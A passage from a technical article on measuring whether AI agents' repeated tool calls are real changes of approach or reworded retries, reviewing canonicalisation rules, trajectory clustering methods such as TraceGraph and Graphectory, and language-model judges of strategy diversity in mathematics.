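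The labels are fairly consistent, since a second language model agreed with the first on 95% of a test sample. But each label is based only on neighbouring queries. If an agent asks about a hotel's owner, then its headquarters, then its owner again, the last change would count as exploration, although the third query repeats the first. Ning and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the searches succeeded, and they note that an agent may repeat a query to verify an answer, so a repeated query isn't always a retry of a failed search.

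This evidence comes from agents that use a real tool, but it covers only one kind of rewording. An agent with a command line can also switch from curl to wget while still relying on the dead host, and comparing search queries doesn't show how often agents do this.

Counting reworded retries as new approaches makes an agent look more inventive than it is. Seah and colleagues measured "approach diversity" as the number of distinct messages an agent sent to its tools. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's diversity rose by about 142% while its average score fell by about 39%. They acknowledge that the measure is incomplete. Some of the new messages may have been new approaches, but a more random model would also produce more wordings of the same approach.

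A looser matching rule may also flag ordinary exploration. *CARE-PO* (2026) uses the broad label "blind retry" for calls that closely match an earlier one in tool, arguments and result, but its exact rule counts only what it calls the unambiguous case. Chen and colleagues tried a broader rule on the same CodeGym runs, flagging calls to the same tool with different arguments if the result was identical or the change to the arguments was small. With the full log, 75.7% of tasks contained such a call, while 28.6% contained an exact loop. These near-duplicates were more common in tasks that the agent solved, which suggests that many were ordinary exploration.

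Matching on results alone has a similar problem. If the host and both mirrors return the same timeout message, A's attempted downloads from all three servers count as one route.

### What canonicalisation decides

Two calls match if and only if κ gives the same output for both, so an analyst who chooses κ has already taken a view of which differences matter. A's log shows how much can depend on it:

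| Differences that κ removes | Groups in A's log | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {7}, {8}, {9} | 8 |
| Timeout | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {7}, {8}, {9} | 7 |
| Timeout and download program | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6}, {7, 8}, {9} | 4 |
| Timeout, download program and server | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, {9} | 2 |

The third row gives the same groups as sorting the attempts by which server must be up. The fourth row would hide A's move to the mirrors. The log contains no information about which differences κ should remove.

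Developers sometimes make this choice for reasons unrelated to routes. *ReTreVal* (2026) compares only the tool's name and the first 80 characters of its input. Two download commands with the same first 80 characters would match, even if one pointed to the host's copy of a file and the other to an unrelated file.

A rule can safely ignore the order of arguments when each argument has a name, as in a call with separate fields for row and column. This is not safe for shell commands, because "cp old new" copies the file "old" to "new", and "cp new old" does the reverse. A rule can usually ignore differences in whitespace too, but in Python the indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition.

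Chen and colleagues measured how some of these choices affected the number of training examples they extracted from loops. Their standard rule produced 9,403 examples. Without canonicalisation the number fell to 9,294, and when they also accepted results that were at least 90% similar, it rose to 10,265. These changes are small, but CodeGym's calls are short and have a regular format, while shell commands can vary far more.

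Removing the timeout from A's commands takes a few lines of code. Removing the download program is harder, because κ would have to detect that A's Python script downloads a file from the host and that B's Python script does not.

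## How are actions clustered into routes?

A clustering program sorts items into groups so that similar items end up together. Researchers use such programs on agents' logs to find repeats that exact rules miss, such as a download that fails first with curl and then with wget. The work usually has five steps, and a choice at any of them can change the number of groups:

1. Cut the log into units, such as single steps or whole attempts.
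2. Encode each unit in a form that a program can compare, such as a set of labels or a list of numbers.
3. Define a distance between two encoded units.
4. Link units that are close to each other.
5. Choose where to cut, meaning how close units must be to share a group.

Much of the work on agents clusters single steps or summaries of many runs. The best-tested method for grouping whole solutions comes from mathematics.

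### Cutting the log into attempts

The first step matters especially for agents, because they often gather information between attempts. Between its fifth and sixth attempts, agent A might have checked its network connection, read a help page and listed the known mirrors. None of these actions is an attempt to get the file. If the program treats every action as a unit, these actions form their own groups, and "listing the mirrors" looks like a route. If the program attaches them to the nearest attempt instead, two downloads may look different only because A read a help page before one of them.

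*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) labelled every step in 3,326 runs of coding agents with a stage, such as installing software, inspecting and debugging, or changing the code. In failed runs, agents spent a disproportionate share of their steps on early setup and repeated inspection. Inspection therefore clutters the logs of failed runs, where a count of routes would be most useful.

Li and colleagues' tool separates steps that only inspect from steps that change the code or the environment. This is a reasonable way to find attempts in software repair, where an attempt has to edit something. It would work badly for A, whose failed downloads would probably count as inspection because a download that times out leaves the machine unchanged.

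Dividing a log into attempts is a separate problem, and two sets of instructions for language models lead to very different divisions. *EmbodiExp* (2026) tells the model to start a new unit when the agent's objective changes and to keep retries and alternative candidates together, so a failure alone doesn't start a new unit. A's whole log would be one unit, because A was trying to get the same file throughout. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), which deals with mathematical reasoning, starts a new unit only when the strategy changes and merges each plan with its execution. This would put A's five downloads from the host into one unit. That may be correct, but the model dividing the log then determines what counts as a route before clustering begins.

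For counting routes, a better boundary is where the agent learns whether a try worked, as in Majgaonkar and colleagues' loops from diagnosis to verification. Retries then remain separate units, and later steps of the pipeline determine which units share a route.

A program can also cut a log at several levels of detail. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent read each log, mark where the work changed, and then look for finer changes inside each part. One part might be "deploy git server", with "diagnose SSH access" inside it. On 405 runs, this method scored 0.764 for agreement with human stage labels, where 1 would be a perfect match. A statistical method scored 0.663, and grouping by raw action scored 0.541.

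Grouping steps by their raw actions worked badly because one tool can serve many purposes. In three runs of a server setup task, 102 of the 105 login steps were labelled only "run", as were 97 unrelated steps. Zheng and colleagues' method grouped the login steps together and revealed that the agents kept retrying variants of an SSH connection instead of fixing the faulty credentials. These steps made up 21% of the agents' operations but 46% of the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. However, a single stage such as "Diagnose SSH access" contains many attempts, which may or may not share a route.

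A single step can be too large to treat as one action. For example, an agent can write one shell command that runs curl and, if that fails, runs wget. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split combined commands into their parts before analysing a run.

### Encoding the units

Clustering can't separate trajectories by a difference that their encoding leaves out. *Goal-driven Variant Categorization* (2026) notes that methods for clustering business-process logs differ mainly in how they encode the logs. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) notes that, for robots too, the choice of encoding determines what the method treats as similar.

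Two common encodings are a set of labels, such as the tool and the type of error, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so a program can compare two attempts even if they share no words. However, nobody can tell from the numbers which differences they reflect.

The encoding can also cover the action, the result or both. *TopoCurate* (2026) computes embeddings and merges two steps only if both their tool calls and their results are very similar. An order change that succeeds is therefore a different state from the same order change that returns an error. This helps track an agent's situation, but like Chen and colleagues' signatures, it can separate a retry from the original attempt if the two return different errors.

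### TraceGraph: a map of similar steps

*TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,329 runs by five models on 427 tasks, including web searches, software repairs and command-line work. It takes a single step as its unit and builds one graph for each task from the steps of all the runs. The graph doesn't show which model took each step.

Each step gets a set of keys, which are labels that fixed rules extract from the log:

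| Key | What it records | A's first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | the name of the tool | Bash |
| Action type | a broad class, such as edit, read or search | shell command |
| Command class | the family of shell command | curl |
| Observation pattern | signs of an error, a timeout, a passed test and so on | timeout |
| File cue | file extensions and the last parts of file paths | data.csv |
| Phase | the early, middle or late third of the run | early |

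The right-hand column is an illustration. For web searches, Nian and colleagues add the website's domain, whether the query is new, and how many different sites the agent has seen. The keys leave out the agent's reasoning, so an agent can't make a retry look new by announcing a different approach.

The similarity of steps i and j, with key sets Kᵢ and Kⱼ, is

sim(i, j) = W(Kᵢ ∩ Kⱼ) / W(Kᵢ ∪ Kⱼ)

where W adds up the weights of the keys in a set. The top of the fraction covers the keys that both steps have, and the bottom covers the keys that at least one of them has. The weight is the inverse document frequency, which is larger for rarer keys. In its usual form it is log(N/n), where N is the number of steps and n is the number of steps with that key. A key that every step has gets a weight of zero, while a particular error in a particular file counts for a lot.

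Suppose A's first, fourth and seventh attempts are single steps that all end in a timeout. Let the weights be 3 for the file name, 2 for the timeout, 3 for curl, 4 for wget and 1 for each phase, with zero for the tool and action type. The similarities are:

- Attempts 1 and 4, curl and wget from the host: 5/14, or 0.36
- Attempts 1 and 7, curl from the host and from mirror 2: 8/10, or 0.80

Under the formula, the first attempt is much closer to the one on another server than to the fourth, although the first and fourth depend on the same dead host. This happens because the keys for command-line tasks don't include the server. If we add a server key, with a weight of 3 for the dead host and 6 for the rarer mirror, the first attempt's similarity becomes 8/17 (0.47) to the fourth and 8/19 (0.42) to the one on the mirror. The phase key causes another problem, because it makes an early command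 look less similar to a late repeat than to an immediate one.

Nian and colleagues next link two steps if each is among the other's six nearest neighbours. Because the link has to be mutual, an unusual step doesn't join a group just because nothing else is closer to it. They then divide the graph into blocks, or biconnected components. A block with three or more steps stays connected if any one of them is removed. Blocks meet at junctions, or articulation points, which are steps whose removal would split the graph. Nian and colleagues interpret the junctions as changes of strategy or phase.

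Blocks partly solve the problem of chains of small differences. If x and z are each linked only to y, then y is a junction and x and z fall into separate blocks. But a ring of links always lies within one block. A's four downloads, by curl or wget from the host or mirror 2, form a ring if each is linked to the two that differ from it in one detail, so all four would share a block. A junction also belongs to every block it joins, so the blocks overlap until the researcher assigns each junction to one of them.

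### Checking the blocks and junctions

To check the blocks, two annotators compared 400 pairs of steps without knowing which pairs shared a block. Excluding the pairs they were unsure about, they judged 84.8% of pairs within a block to be similar (162 of 191), compared with 40.2% of pairs from different blocks (72 of 179). The blocks therefore partly match people's judgments of similarity, but they also separate many steps that people would group together. A task's graph had about 16 blocks on average, so most pairs of steps probably lie in different blocks. If the sampled pairs were typical, most pairs of similar steps were also split between blocks.

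The gap between the two percentages was 89 points for software repair but only 25 for command-line tasks, which are the most similar to A's and B's tasks.

The annotators also examined 100 places where a run crossed a junction. They saw at least a minor change of strategy or phase in 82 of them, 4.6 times the rate for random pairs of consecutive steps. This supports using junctions as markers of change, but the changes could be small. In one example that the annotators labelled a clear change of phase, the agent read a script that collects data and then read the script that runs the whole pipeline. The agent was still finding out how the program worked and had not taken a new route.

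Annotators were told to call two steps similar if they belonged to the same local subtask, debugging phase, or way of gathering evidence or using tools. In one pair they judged similar, the agent looked at a part of a file about Morse code and at another part of the same file about a different cipher. A block is therefore a kind of state that an agent can be in, such as "inspecting this file", and not a route. B's rebuild of the file would pass through several blocks as B read the raw logs, wrote the script and ran it, and another route could pass through some of the same blocks.

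A route would be closer to a path through the blocks. Nian and colleagues take a step toward this by marking blocks where runs tend to succeed as cores and blocks where they tend to fail as traps. A run that visits a trap and later reaches a core counts as a repair. On software repair tasks, the share of runs with a repair was 11.1 percentage points higher among successful runs than among failed ones. On command-line tasks, the difference was 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. The trap label is based on the outcomes of runs, so it doesn't mean the agent's approach was wrong. Annotators judged 36% of the traps they examined to be exploration.

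The traps were useful in an experiment. When a software agent entered a state that resembled a known trap, Nian and colleagues continued the run from that point under different settings. Raising the temperature increased the success rate from 40.4% to 43.5%. They didn't test whether the extra successes came from new routes or from better execution of the old ones.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) also treats a run as a path through states, but it finds the states by clustering embeddings of actions and observations. The clustering algorithm sets the number of states automatically and puts isolated steps in a separate outlier group. A simple classifier then predicted whether a run would succeed, using only which states it visited and how often. Across nine combinations of benchmark and model, the classifier ranked a successful run above a failed one 69% to 92% of the time.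 Adding the order of neighbouring states changed this by at most 3.5 points. Predicting success is a poor test of whether the states identify routes, however, because different routes may both succeed and two runs on the same route may have different outcomes.

### Clustering whole solutions

Mathematics allows a more direct test, because each solution is already a single unit. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new training method made a seven-billion-parameter model use more strategies. They compared it with standard reinforcement learning on 500 problems, with 32 solutions per problem from each model. For the 441 problems on which both models had at least eight correct solutions, they repeatedly drew eight correct solutions per model at random, so that neither model could score higher merely by being right more often.

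Fu and colleagues removed the final answers, computed an embedding of each solution and clustered the two models' solutions together. The distance between two solutions is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is zero when they point in the same direction. The clustering method, average linkage, starts with each solution in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters with the smallest average distance

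D(A, B) = Σ d(a, b) / (|A| × |B|)

where the sum runs over every pair with one solution a from cluster A and one solution b from cluster B. It stops when the smallest average exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose the distance is 0.1 between solutions x and y, 0.3 between x and z, and 0.5 between y and z. The method merges x and y first. The average distance from z to that pair is 0.4, so z stays separate under a threshold of 0.35, even though it is only 0.3 from x. Averaging makes it less likely that a chain of solutions, each similar to the next, will merge into one cluster. The clusters form a partition, unlike TraceGraph's blocks.

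The threshold largely determines the number of clusters, so a researcher who tried several thresholds could pick the one that favoured the new method. Fu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the threshold on labelled pairs of solutions before they compared the models. Two annotators had labelled 600 pairs as using the same strategy or different strategies, without knowing which training method had produced the solutions. Two solutions counted as using the same strategy if they shared a mathematical plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution, even if their wording or notation differed.

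The annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of pairs on which the annotators agree, and e is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. This kappa is unrelated to the function κ that canonicalises tool calls. If both annotators call half the pairs "same", e is 0.5, and 91% agreement gives a kappa of 0.82. If both call only a fifth of the pairs "same", e rises to 0.68, and 91% agreement gives 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 0.82 suggests that people can apply this definition of a strategy consistently.

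On labelled pairs that Fu and colleagues had set aside for testing, the clustering had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. For pairs of attempts, these mean:

- **Precision** is the share of the pairs in the same cluster that annotators also call the same. Over-merging lowers it.
- **Recall** is the share of the pairs that annotators call the same that also share a cluster. Over-splitting lowers it.

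A program could get perfect recall by putting everything in one cluster, so researchers report both precision and recall, or combine them in a single score called F1. Fu and colleagues used F1 to choose the threshold.

Good scores on pairs don't guarantee an accurate count of strategies. If eight solutions all use one strategy but the program puts one of them in a cluster by itself, it separates 7 of the 28 pairs. Recall is still 75%, but the count is two instead of one.

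The model with standard training had 2.31 clusters per problem and the model with the new training had 2.68, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). The difference was 0.31 when Fu and colleagues computed the embeddings with a second model, and 0.34 when they matched solutions by length. The result therefore doesn't depend on one embedding model or on longer solutions.

The result could still depend on wording if both embedding models are sensitive to it, and there is evidence that distances between texts often follow wording. The new training method pulls the model towards correct solutions that it would rarely produce, and a solution can be rare because of its phrasing as well as its plan. If the new model's phrasing varies more, the program may split a single strategy across clusters more often. Separate precision and recall figures for the new model and the model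 it is compared with would help settle this, but Fu and colleagues give only one of each. They call the clusters "an operational proxy for strategies", which is fair, and the blinded labels make this proxy better supported than most.

One way to reduce over-splitting is to make small clusters and then merge them. In *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), also about mathematics, an algorithm found fine-grained clusters. The researchers then read typical correct solutions from each and merged the clusters that followed the same procedure. Reading a few examples per cluster takes much less time than comparing every pair, but the number of routes then depends on what the readers count as the same procedure.

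### From solutions to agents' attempts

Fu and colleagues didn't test agents that use tools, and their method would be harder to apply to such agents. They clustered only correct solutions, whereas most of the attempts in A's and B's logs failed. A failed attempt may stop before it shows how it was meant to work. The text also includes whatever the tools returned, so B's rebuild might contain thousands of lines of raw logs and only a few that show the plan.

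*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that clusters agents' steps by their embeddings. Dar reports that long blocks of code can obscure the differences of interest and that good settings are hard to find. Using a summary of each attempt might work better than using the full text, but the summary's writer would choose which details to keep.

Dar also compares embeddings with two other ways of sorting steps. Embeddings group steps by closeness, text patterns group them by surface form, and a language model can group them by a written definition. Only a definition lets a researcher state directly that a change of server matters and a change of download program doesn't. Embeddings take much less computation than having a large language model read every step, so they remain attractive for a first sort of millions of steps.

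### Graphectory: actions, phases and backtracking

Liu and colleagues represent each agent run as a graph, called a Graphectory, without using distances. Each node is a distinct action with its arguments, so repeating an action exactly leads back to the same node and forms a loop. Some edges follow the order of events, while others connect a directory to its files and a file to its blocks of code. They built these graphs for 4,000 runs, in which two software agents, each paired with four models, tried to fix 500 bugs. Graphs of failed runs were larger and had more loops.

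Actions share a node only if their arguments are identical, so nodes have the same weakness as exact matching. Liu and colleagues therefore also give each action a phase: locating the bug (L), patching the code (P) or validating the patch (V). The phase depends on context, so the same test counts as L if the agent runs it before any patch and as V if it runs it after one.

Writing the phases in order gives a short summary of a run. For one bug, the summaries of two runs were L₅P₅LPV and L₆P, where each subscript counts consecutive actions in the same phase. Liu and colleagues treat two kinds of move as changes of strategy: a backtrack, which returns to an earlier phase (such as P to L), and a shortcut, which skips a phase (such as L to V). To see why an agent backtracked, they check whether its last action before the backtrack had failed. An agent may also return to the code after a successful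 edit, for example to find suitable tests.

However, a change of phase is weak evidence of a new route. The agent in the first run edited a file several times, looked at it again and edited another part, while the agent in the second run edited the same file once. Both fixed the bug with almost the same patch. If a route is a way of fixing the bug, the two runs probably ended on the same one, although their summaries look quite different. An agent could also switch to a different idea for a fix without leaving the patching phase, and the summary would show no change.

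The notation would work better for routes with different letters, and Liu and colleagues designed it so that users can choose their own. With D for downloading from a file server, I for installing a package, S for searching the disk, R for rebuilding the file and U for asking the user, the logs become:

- Agent A: D₈I
- Agent B: DSRU

These summaries show that A stayed with one mechanism for eight attempts, while B changed after every failure. To count routes, we have to count distinct letters, not segments, because an agent that downloads, searches the disk and downloads again has three segments but only two mechanisms. A fixed table of commands can't assign the letters reliably, because A's Python scripts need a different letter from B's.

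### Clusters of agents are not routes

Some studies cluster units larger than a run, such as agent configurations. A configuration is a language model together with the framework that supplies its tools and workflow. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 runs from 126 configurations of software agents. They summarised each configuration by 16 features, such as its typical run length, its error rate and how early it starts to edit code. A clustering algorithm then sorted the configurations into five "trajectory types", including a long, exploratory type and a compact type that does nearly all its exploration at the start.

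Despite the name, these types describe the working habits that Ma and colleagues needed for comparing frameworks, not the routes an agent took. Each configuration is a single point, so all its runs are in the same cluster, even if they fixed a bug in entirely different ways. Two configurations can also share a type without having any fixes in common.

Ma and colleagues chose the number of types partly by judgement. The silhouette score, a common measure of how well clusters are separated, was higher for four clusters (0.40) than for five (0.32). They report choosing five because four would have merged agents that locate the bug before editing with agents that alternate between edits and tests. That reason is sensible for giving advice to developers, but someone with another purpose could reasonably have chosen four.

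Ma and colleagues' main result is also a reason not to substitute features such as error rate for routes. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 configurations but less likely to in 48 others. Like the length of a log, the error rate doesn't show whether an agent is stuck.

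## How well do language models judge whether two attempts differ?

A judge is a language model that labels or groups attempts by following written instructions, called a rubric. The rubric can explicitly define a route. A judge can assign each step a label from a fixed list, decide whether two attempts share a route, or sort a set of attempts into groups. Studies of agents have mostly used fixed lists, and the closest tests of comparing pairs and sorting into groups come from mathematics.

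### Labels from a fixed list

*Agent-Diff* used Gemini 3 Flash to judge 4,032 runs, one for each combination of nine models, 224 tasks, and prompts with or without documentation. For each run, the judge marked each of 14 recovery strategies as present or absent and had to quote an excerpt as evidence. Four of the 14 labels distinguish kinds of retry from a new approach. The shares in the table cover the 3,625 runs in which the judge found at least one recovery strategy. The examples from agent A's log are illustrations.

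| Code | Meaning | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry same | repeats the action unchanged | 12.1% | attempt 2, the same curl command |
| Retry with modified parameters | changes an ID, a format or a value | 49.8% | attempt 3, a longer timeout |
| Switch tool | uses another tool for the same goal | 7.6% | attempt 4, wget |
| Change strategy | abandons the approach for a different method | 40.8% | attempt 9, the pip install |

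A's sixth attempt, curl from mirror 1, is harder to classify. Only one value in the command changes, so it fits "modified parameters", but it is the first attempt that doesn't need the dead host. Correcting a mistyped folder number would get the same code. None of the codes records whether the agent has stopped relying on the condition that failed.

The judge also coded whole runs, so a run with five changes of strategy gets the same "change strategy" code as a run with one. A and B would both get it. A's other codes would show that it had retried, but not that it spent eight attempts on downloads. Coding each attempt separately would fix this, although counting the changes still wouldn't give the number of routes. If A returned to the host after the pip install failed, it would get "change strategy" again for a route it had already tried.

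For eight of the nine models, runs with an unchanged retry scored 11 to 36 points lower than other runs. Hard tasks may cause both the retries and the low scores. The gap may also come from the judge, whose input included the run's score and one of the best runs on the same task. A failed run's score may make the judge more likely to label the run's steps as pointless repeats. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the score out of the input.

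### Comparing two attempts

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, wanted training data in which each mathematics problem comes with several different solutions. To find such solutions, they had a language model summarise each one as a short list of steps and then computed an embedding of every step. The distance between solutions A and B is

D(A, B) = (1/m) Σ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

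where A is the solution with fewer steps, m is the number of those steps, and d is the same distance between embeddings that Fu and colleagues used for clustering. In words, the method matches each step of the shorter solution to the nearest step of the longer one and averages the distances. A wordier version of the same solution should therefore stay close to the original.

One problem is to find the constant term of a sum of polynomial products. One solution multiplies everything out and reads off the constant, while another multiplies only the constant terms. The distance between these two solutions was at the 44th percentile of a large sample of pairs when measured with embeddings of the full texts, and at the 87th when measured step by step.

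The method could miss differences between agents' logs because it ignores extra steps in the longer one. Suppose one attempt only runs curl, and another runs curl and then rebuilds the file from raw logs. The distance between them would be close to zero, unless the researcher had first split the second attempt in two.

To test the method, Ju and colleagues used it to pick the most different pair of solutions for each of 100 problems. Qwen3-14B then judged whether the two solutions used different strategies. It judged that they did in 53% of the pairs, compared with 48% of pairs picked using embeddings of whole summaries, 40% of those picked using embeddings of full solutions, and 27% of random pairs.

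These percentages depend on the judge, which Ju and colleagues checked on 100 pairs chosen and labelled by people. It recognised 41 of the 50 pairs with different strategies and 37 of the 50 with the same strategy. So it called 26% of the same-strategy pairs different, which is almost the pass rate of the random pairs. If p is the true share of different pairs, and the judge made errors at the same rates in the main test, then

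0.53 = 0.82p + 0.26(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.48 for the new method. The same correction gives 0.25 for embeddings of full solutions and 0.02 for random pairs. The order of the methods doesn't change, but the judge made random pairs look far more varied than they probably were. The corrected figures are rough, since the samples are small and people picked the validation pairs by hand.

The rubric may have caused some of the false differences. It defines different strategies as independent high-level choices that change the whole solution. But it also requires the judge to assume that all solutions to the problem share a high-level strategy, and to look for differences within that strategy. A judge that follows this instruction will count differences too small to meet the definition.

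False differences do more harm when a log contains many retries. If researchers compare mechanisms, A's first eight attempts share a route, so 28 of the 36 pairs in its log should be judged the same. A judge with these error rates would wrongly call about seven of those 28 pairs different and correctly call about seven of the other eight different, so about half of its "different" verdicts would be wrong.

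Like similarity, a judge's verdicts on pairs may not be transitive, so the researcher may need another rule to turn them into a partition. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 2,016 for 64 attempts.

### Different approaches in mathematics

Lee and colleagues avoided these problems by having a judge divide a whole set of solutions into groups. Under their definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

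- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structural definitions, meaning how the solution sets up the problem, for example with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution
- the representational viewpoint, such as geometry with coordinates or without them

Two solutions therefore share an approach only if they match in all three respects. This resembles grouping A's attempts by both tool and server, which gave more groups than using either one alone.

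To test whether people could apply the definition, the researchers recruited 17 annotators with degrees in engineering-related fields. Two annotators independently labelled each of 80 pairs of solutions, four pairs from each of 20 problems. The two labels matched for 64 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16. The researchers had chosen the pairs so that about half shared an approach, so guessing would give about 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.6. Kappa was 0.82 for the labels that Fu and colleagues used to set their clustering threshold.

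Agreement also varied widely by subject. Annotators agreed on 91% of pairs in intermediate algebra, but on only 67% in geometry and 67% in counting and probability. 67% is about a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

### Why text distances fail

Lee and colleagues compared the human labels with two common measures of the distance between texts. One uses the share of two-word sequences that the texts have in common, and the other uses embeddings. Both sometimes gave a larger distance between solutions with the same approach than between solutions with different approaches.

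The first is shared scaffolding, text that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as restated conditions and routine setup. For the median problem, the average word in a solution appeared in 61% of the correct solutions. Both distances were much worse at separating approaches on problems with more of this overlap.

One of the study's examples shows that only a small part of a solution's text may indicate its approach. The task is to find the length of the line that bisects one of the angles of a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. All six solutions use the same theorem to find where this line meets the opposite side. Four then apply a ready-made formula for the length, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. Two of the six also place the triangle's right angle at the wrong corner, which makes no difference because they never use it. Agents' logs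 probably contain even more text that doesn't indicate the approach, since each attempt may come with the same file listings and error messages.

The other reason is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. After even these local changes, solutions with the same approach were further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Swapping curl for wget is a similar change in an agent's log.

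### The judge's instructions

The main judge was GPT-5.2. When the researchers simply asked it to group solutions by approach, it often over-split, separating solutions because of their notation, their formatting or an extra check at the end. They therefore added a list of differences that don't justify a new group:

- notation and variable names
- the order of steps and the level of detail
- algebraic tidying and verification steps
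- equivalent restatements of the same idea

The judge may create a new group only for a substantial difference that changes the main line of the proof, and it must merge doubtful cases. Two solutions should usually share a group if one sentence would explain why both work. The judge names each group and describes its core idea. Before answering, it must review every pair of groups and merge those that differ only in execution.

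Merging when in doubt reduces over-splitting but makes over-merging more likely. The procedure has the same tendency. The judge first sorts batches of up to eight solutions into clusters, then groups one representative from each cluster. This second pass can join clusters, but it can't separate two solutions that the judge wrongly merged within a batch.

Researchers would have to write a different list for agents. It should probably include timeouts, quotation marks and file names. Whether it should include the server depends on the purpose. "The agent copies the file from a server" explains all eight of A's downloads, so the one-sentence test would group the mirrors with the dead host. That grouping works for comparing mechanisms but not for measuring whether A adapted.

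### How accurate was the judge?

GPT-5.2 agreed with the final human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed on only 2 of the 64 clear cases, where both annotators had given the same label, so it must have matched the researchers' ruling on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. That result could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that GPT-5.2 resolves hard cases as the researchers do.

The researchers repeated the check with Claude Sonnet 5, which had the same overall score but made different mistakes:

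| Pairs | GPT-5.2 correct | Claude Sonnet 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 64 on which the annotators agreed | 62 | 57 |
| 16 on which they disagreed | 6 | 11 |
| All 80 | 68 | 68 |

The judge's 85% and the annotators' 80%, which Lee and colleagues describe as comparable, measure different things. The 80% is how often two annotators agreed with each other, and the 85% is how often the judge agreed with labels that the researchers had already settled. On each disputed pair, exactly one of the two annotators matched the final label, so an annotator matched it on 72 of the 80 pairs on average, or 90%. The annotators had an advantage because their own labels helped determine the final ones, but the judge was still probably a little less reliable than a typical annotator.

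The human labels also cover only pairs, but the study's main results come from grouping as many as 64 solutions at a time. The counts could still be wrong, as could Fu and colleagues' clusters.

For the larger experiments, the researchers kept only problems with several workable approaches. GPT-5.2 proposed four plans for each problem, a smaller model tried to carry them out, and GPT-5.2 checked that the successful plans were distinct. About a third of the 7,500 problems had at least three such plans.

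They then tested five measures of diversity against the judge's groups, including the step-by-step distance from Ju and colleagues. They used each measure to pick the more diverse of two sets of four solutions. The measures worked well when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much less well when the sets had two and three approaches, or three and four. On pairs, the step-by-step distance did no better than the two-word sequences. Some of these failures may be the judge's errors, since its groups served as the correct answer. The paraphrase test doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers knew that the rewritten solutions kept their approach.

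### Expected coverage

From the judge's groups, Lee and colleagues calculate cov@N, the number of different approaches to expect among N correct solutions. If a model has produced M correct solutions and group i contains nᵢ of them, the estimate for one problem is

cov@N = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

where the sum runs over the groups and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that N randomly chosen solutions include none from group i. The score for a model is the average over problems. The researchers drew 64 solutions per problem, kept the correct ones and set N to 16.

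Suppose all 64 solutions are correct and fall into groups of 60, 3 and 1. A sample of 16 always includes a solution from the largest group, includes at least one from the group of three 58% of the time, and includes the single solution 25% of the time. So cov@16 is 1 + 0.58 + 0.25 = 1.83. If the three groups were nearly equal in size, cov@16 would be almost exactly 3. A model that can use three approaches but nearly always uses the same one scores below 2.

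Under the formula, each solution that the judge wrongly puts in a group by itself adds N/M to the score, which is 0.25 with 64 correct solutions and 0.5 with 32. The training methods in this study often differ by only a few tenths. The judge could produce such a difference by making this mistake once more per problem for one model than for another.

GPT-5.2 and Claude both found that a three-billion-parameter model's cov@16 fell after training, but they ranked the trained models differently. With GPT-5.2's groups, cov@16 fell from 2.30 to between 1.52 and 1.88 across standard training and the three variants meant to preserve diversity. With Claude's groups, it fell from 2.13 to between 1.71 and 1.79. The variant that rewards unusual equations scored highest of the trained models under GPT-5.2 and lowest under Claude. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, the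 variants' ranges overlapped with the range for standard training. These results support the overall decline but not a ranking of the trained models.

The groups also helped explain the decline. The variant that rewards varied wording made the wording more varied between steps 25 and 100 of training, but 81% of the increase came from pairs of solutions with the same approach.

This measure suits repeated runs better than a single log, because the formula assumes the solutions are independent draws, but A chose each attempt after seeing the previous one fail.

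### Does a different approach make a practical difference?

Lee and colleagues also tested whether different approaches affect results, which is a check that doesn't rely on annotators. They had three small models solve problems by following written plans, and compared sets of 16 solutions that followed either one plan or four. The average quality of a single solution was the same in both kinds of set. When the most common answer in the set decided the result, accuracy with four plans was higher for every model:

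| Model | One plan | Four plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 71.6% |

If the plans had been rewordings of each other, mixing them should have helped much less. The result supports GPT-5.2's judgment that the plans were distinct, though it doesn't show that every plan is in the right group.

In another experiment, researchers trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model to write three solutions with different approaches, and another copy to write one approach in three formats. On olympiad problems, the first copy's solutions were correct 67.6% of the time and the second's 55.5%. The first copy's advantage was 11.7 percentage points on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where it couldn't, the advantage was 3.5 points, which may be chance. For agents too, a route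 they can name but not carry out probably raises the count of distinct routes without making success more likely.

### Using the judge's count as a target

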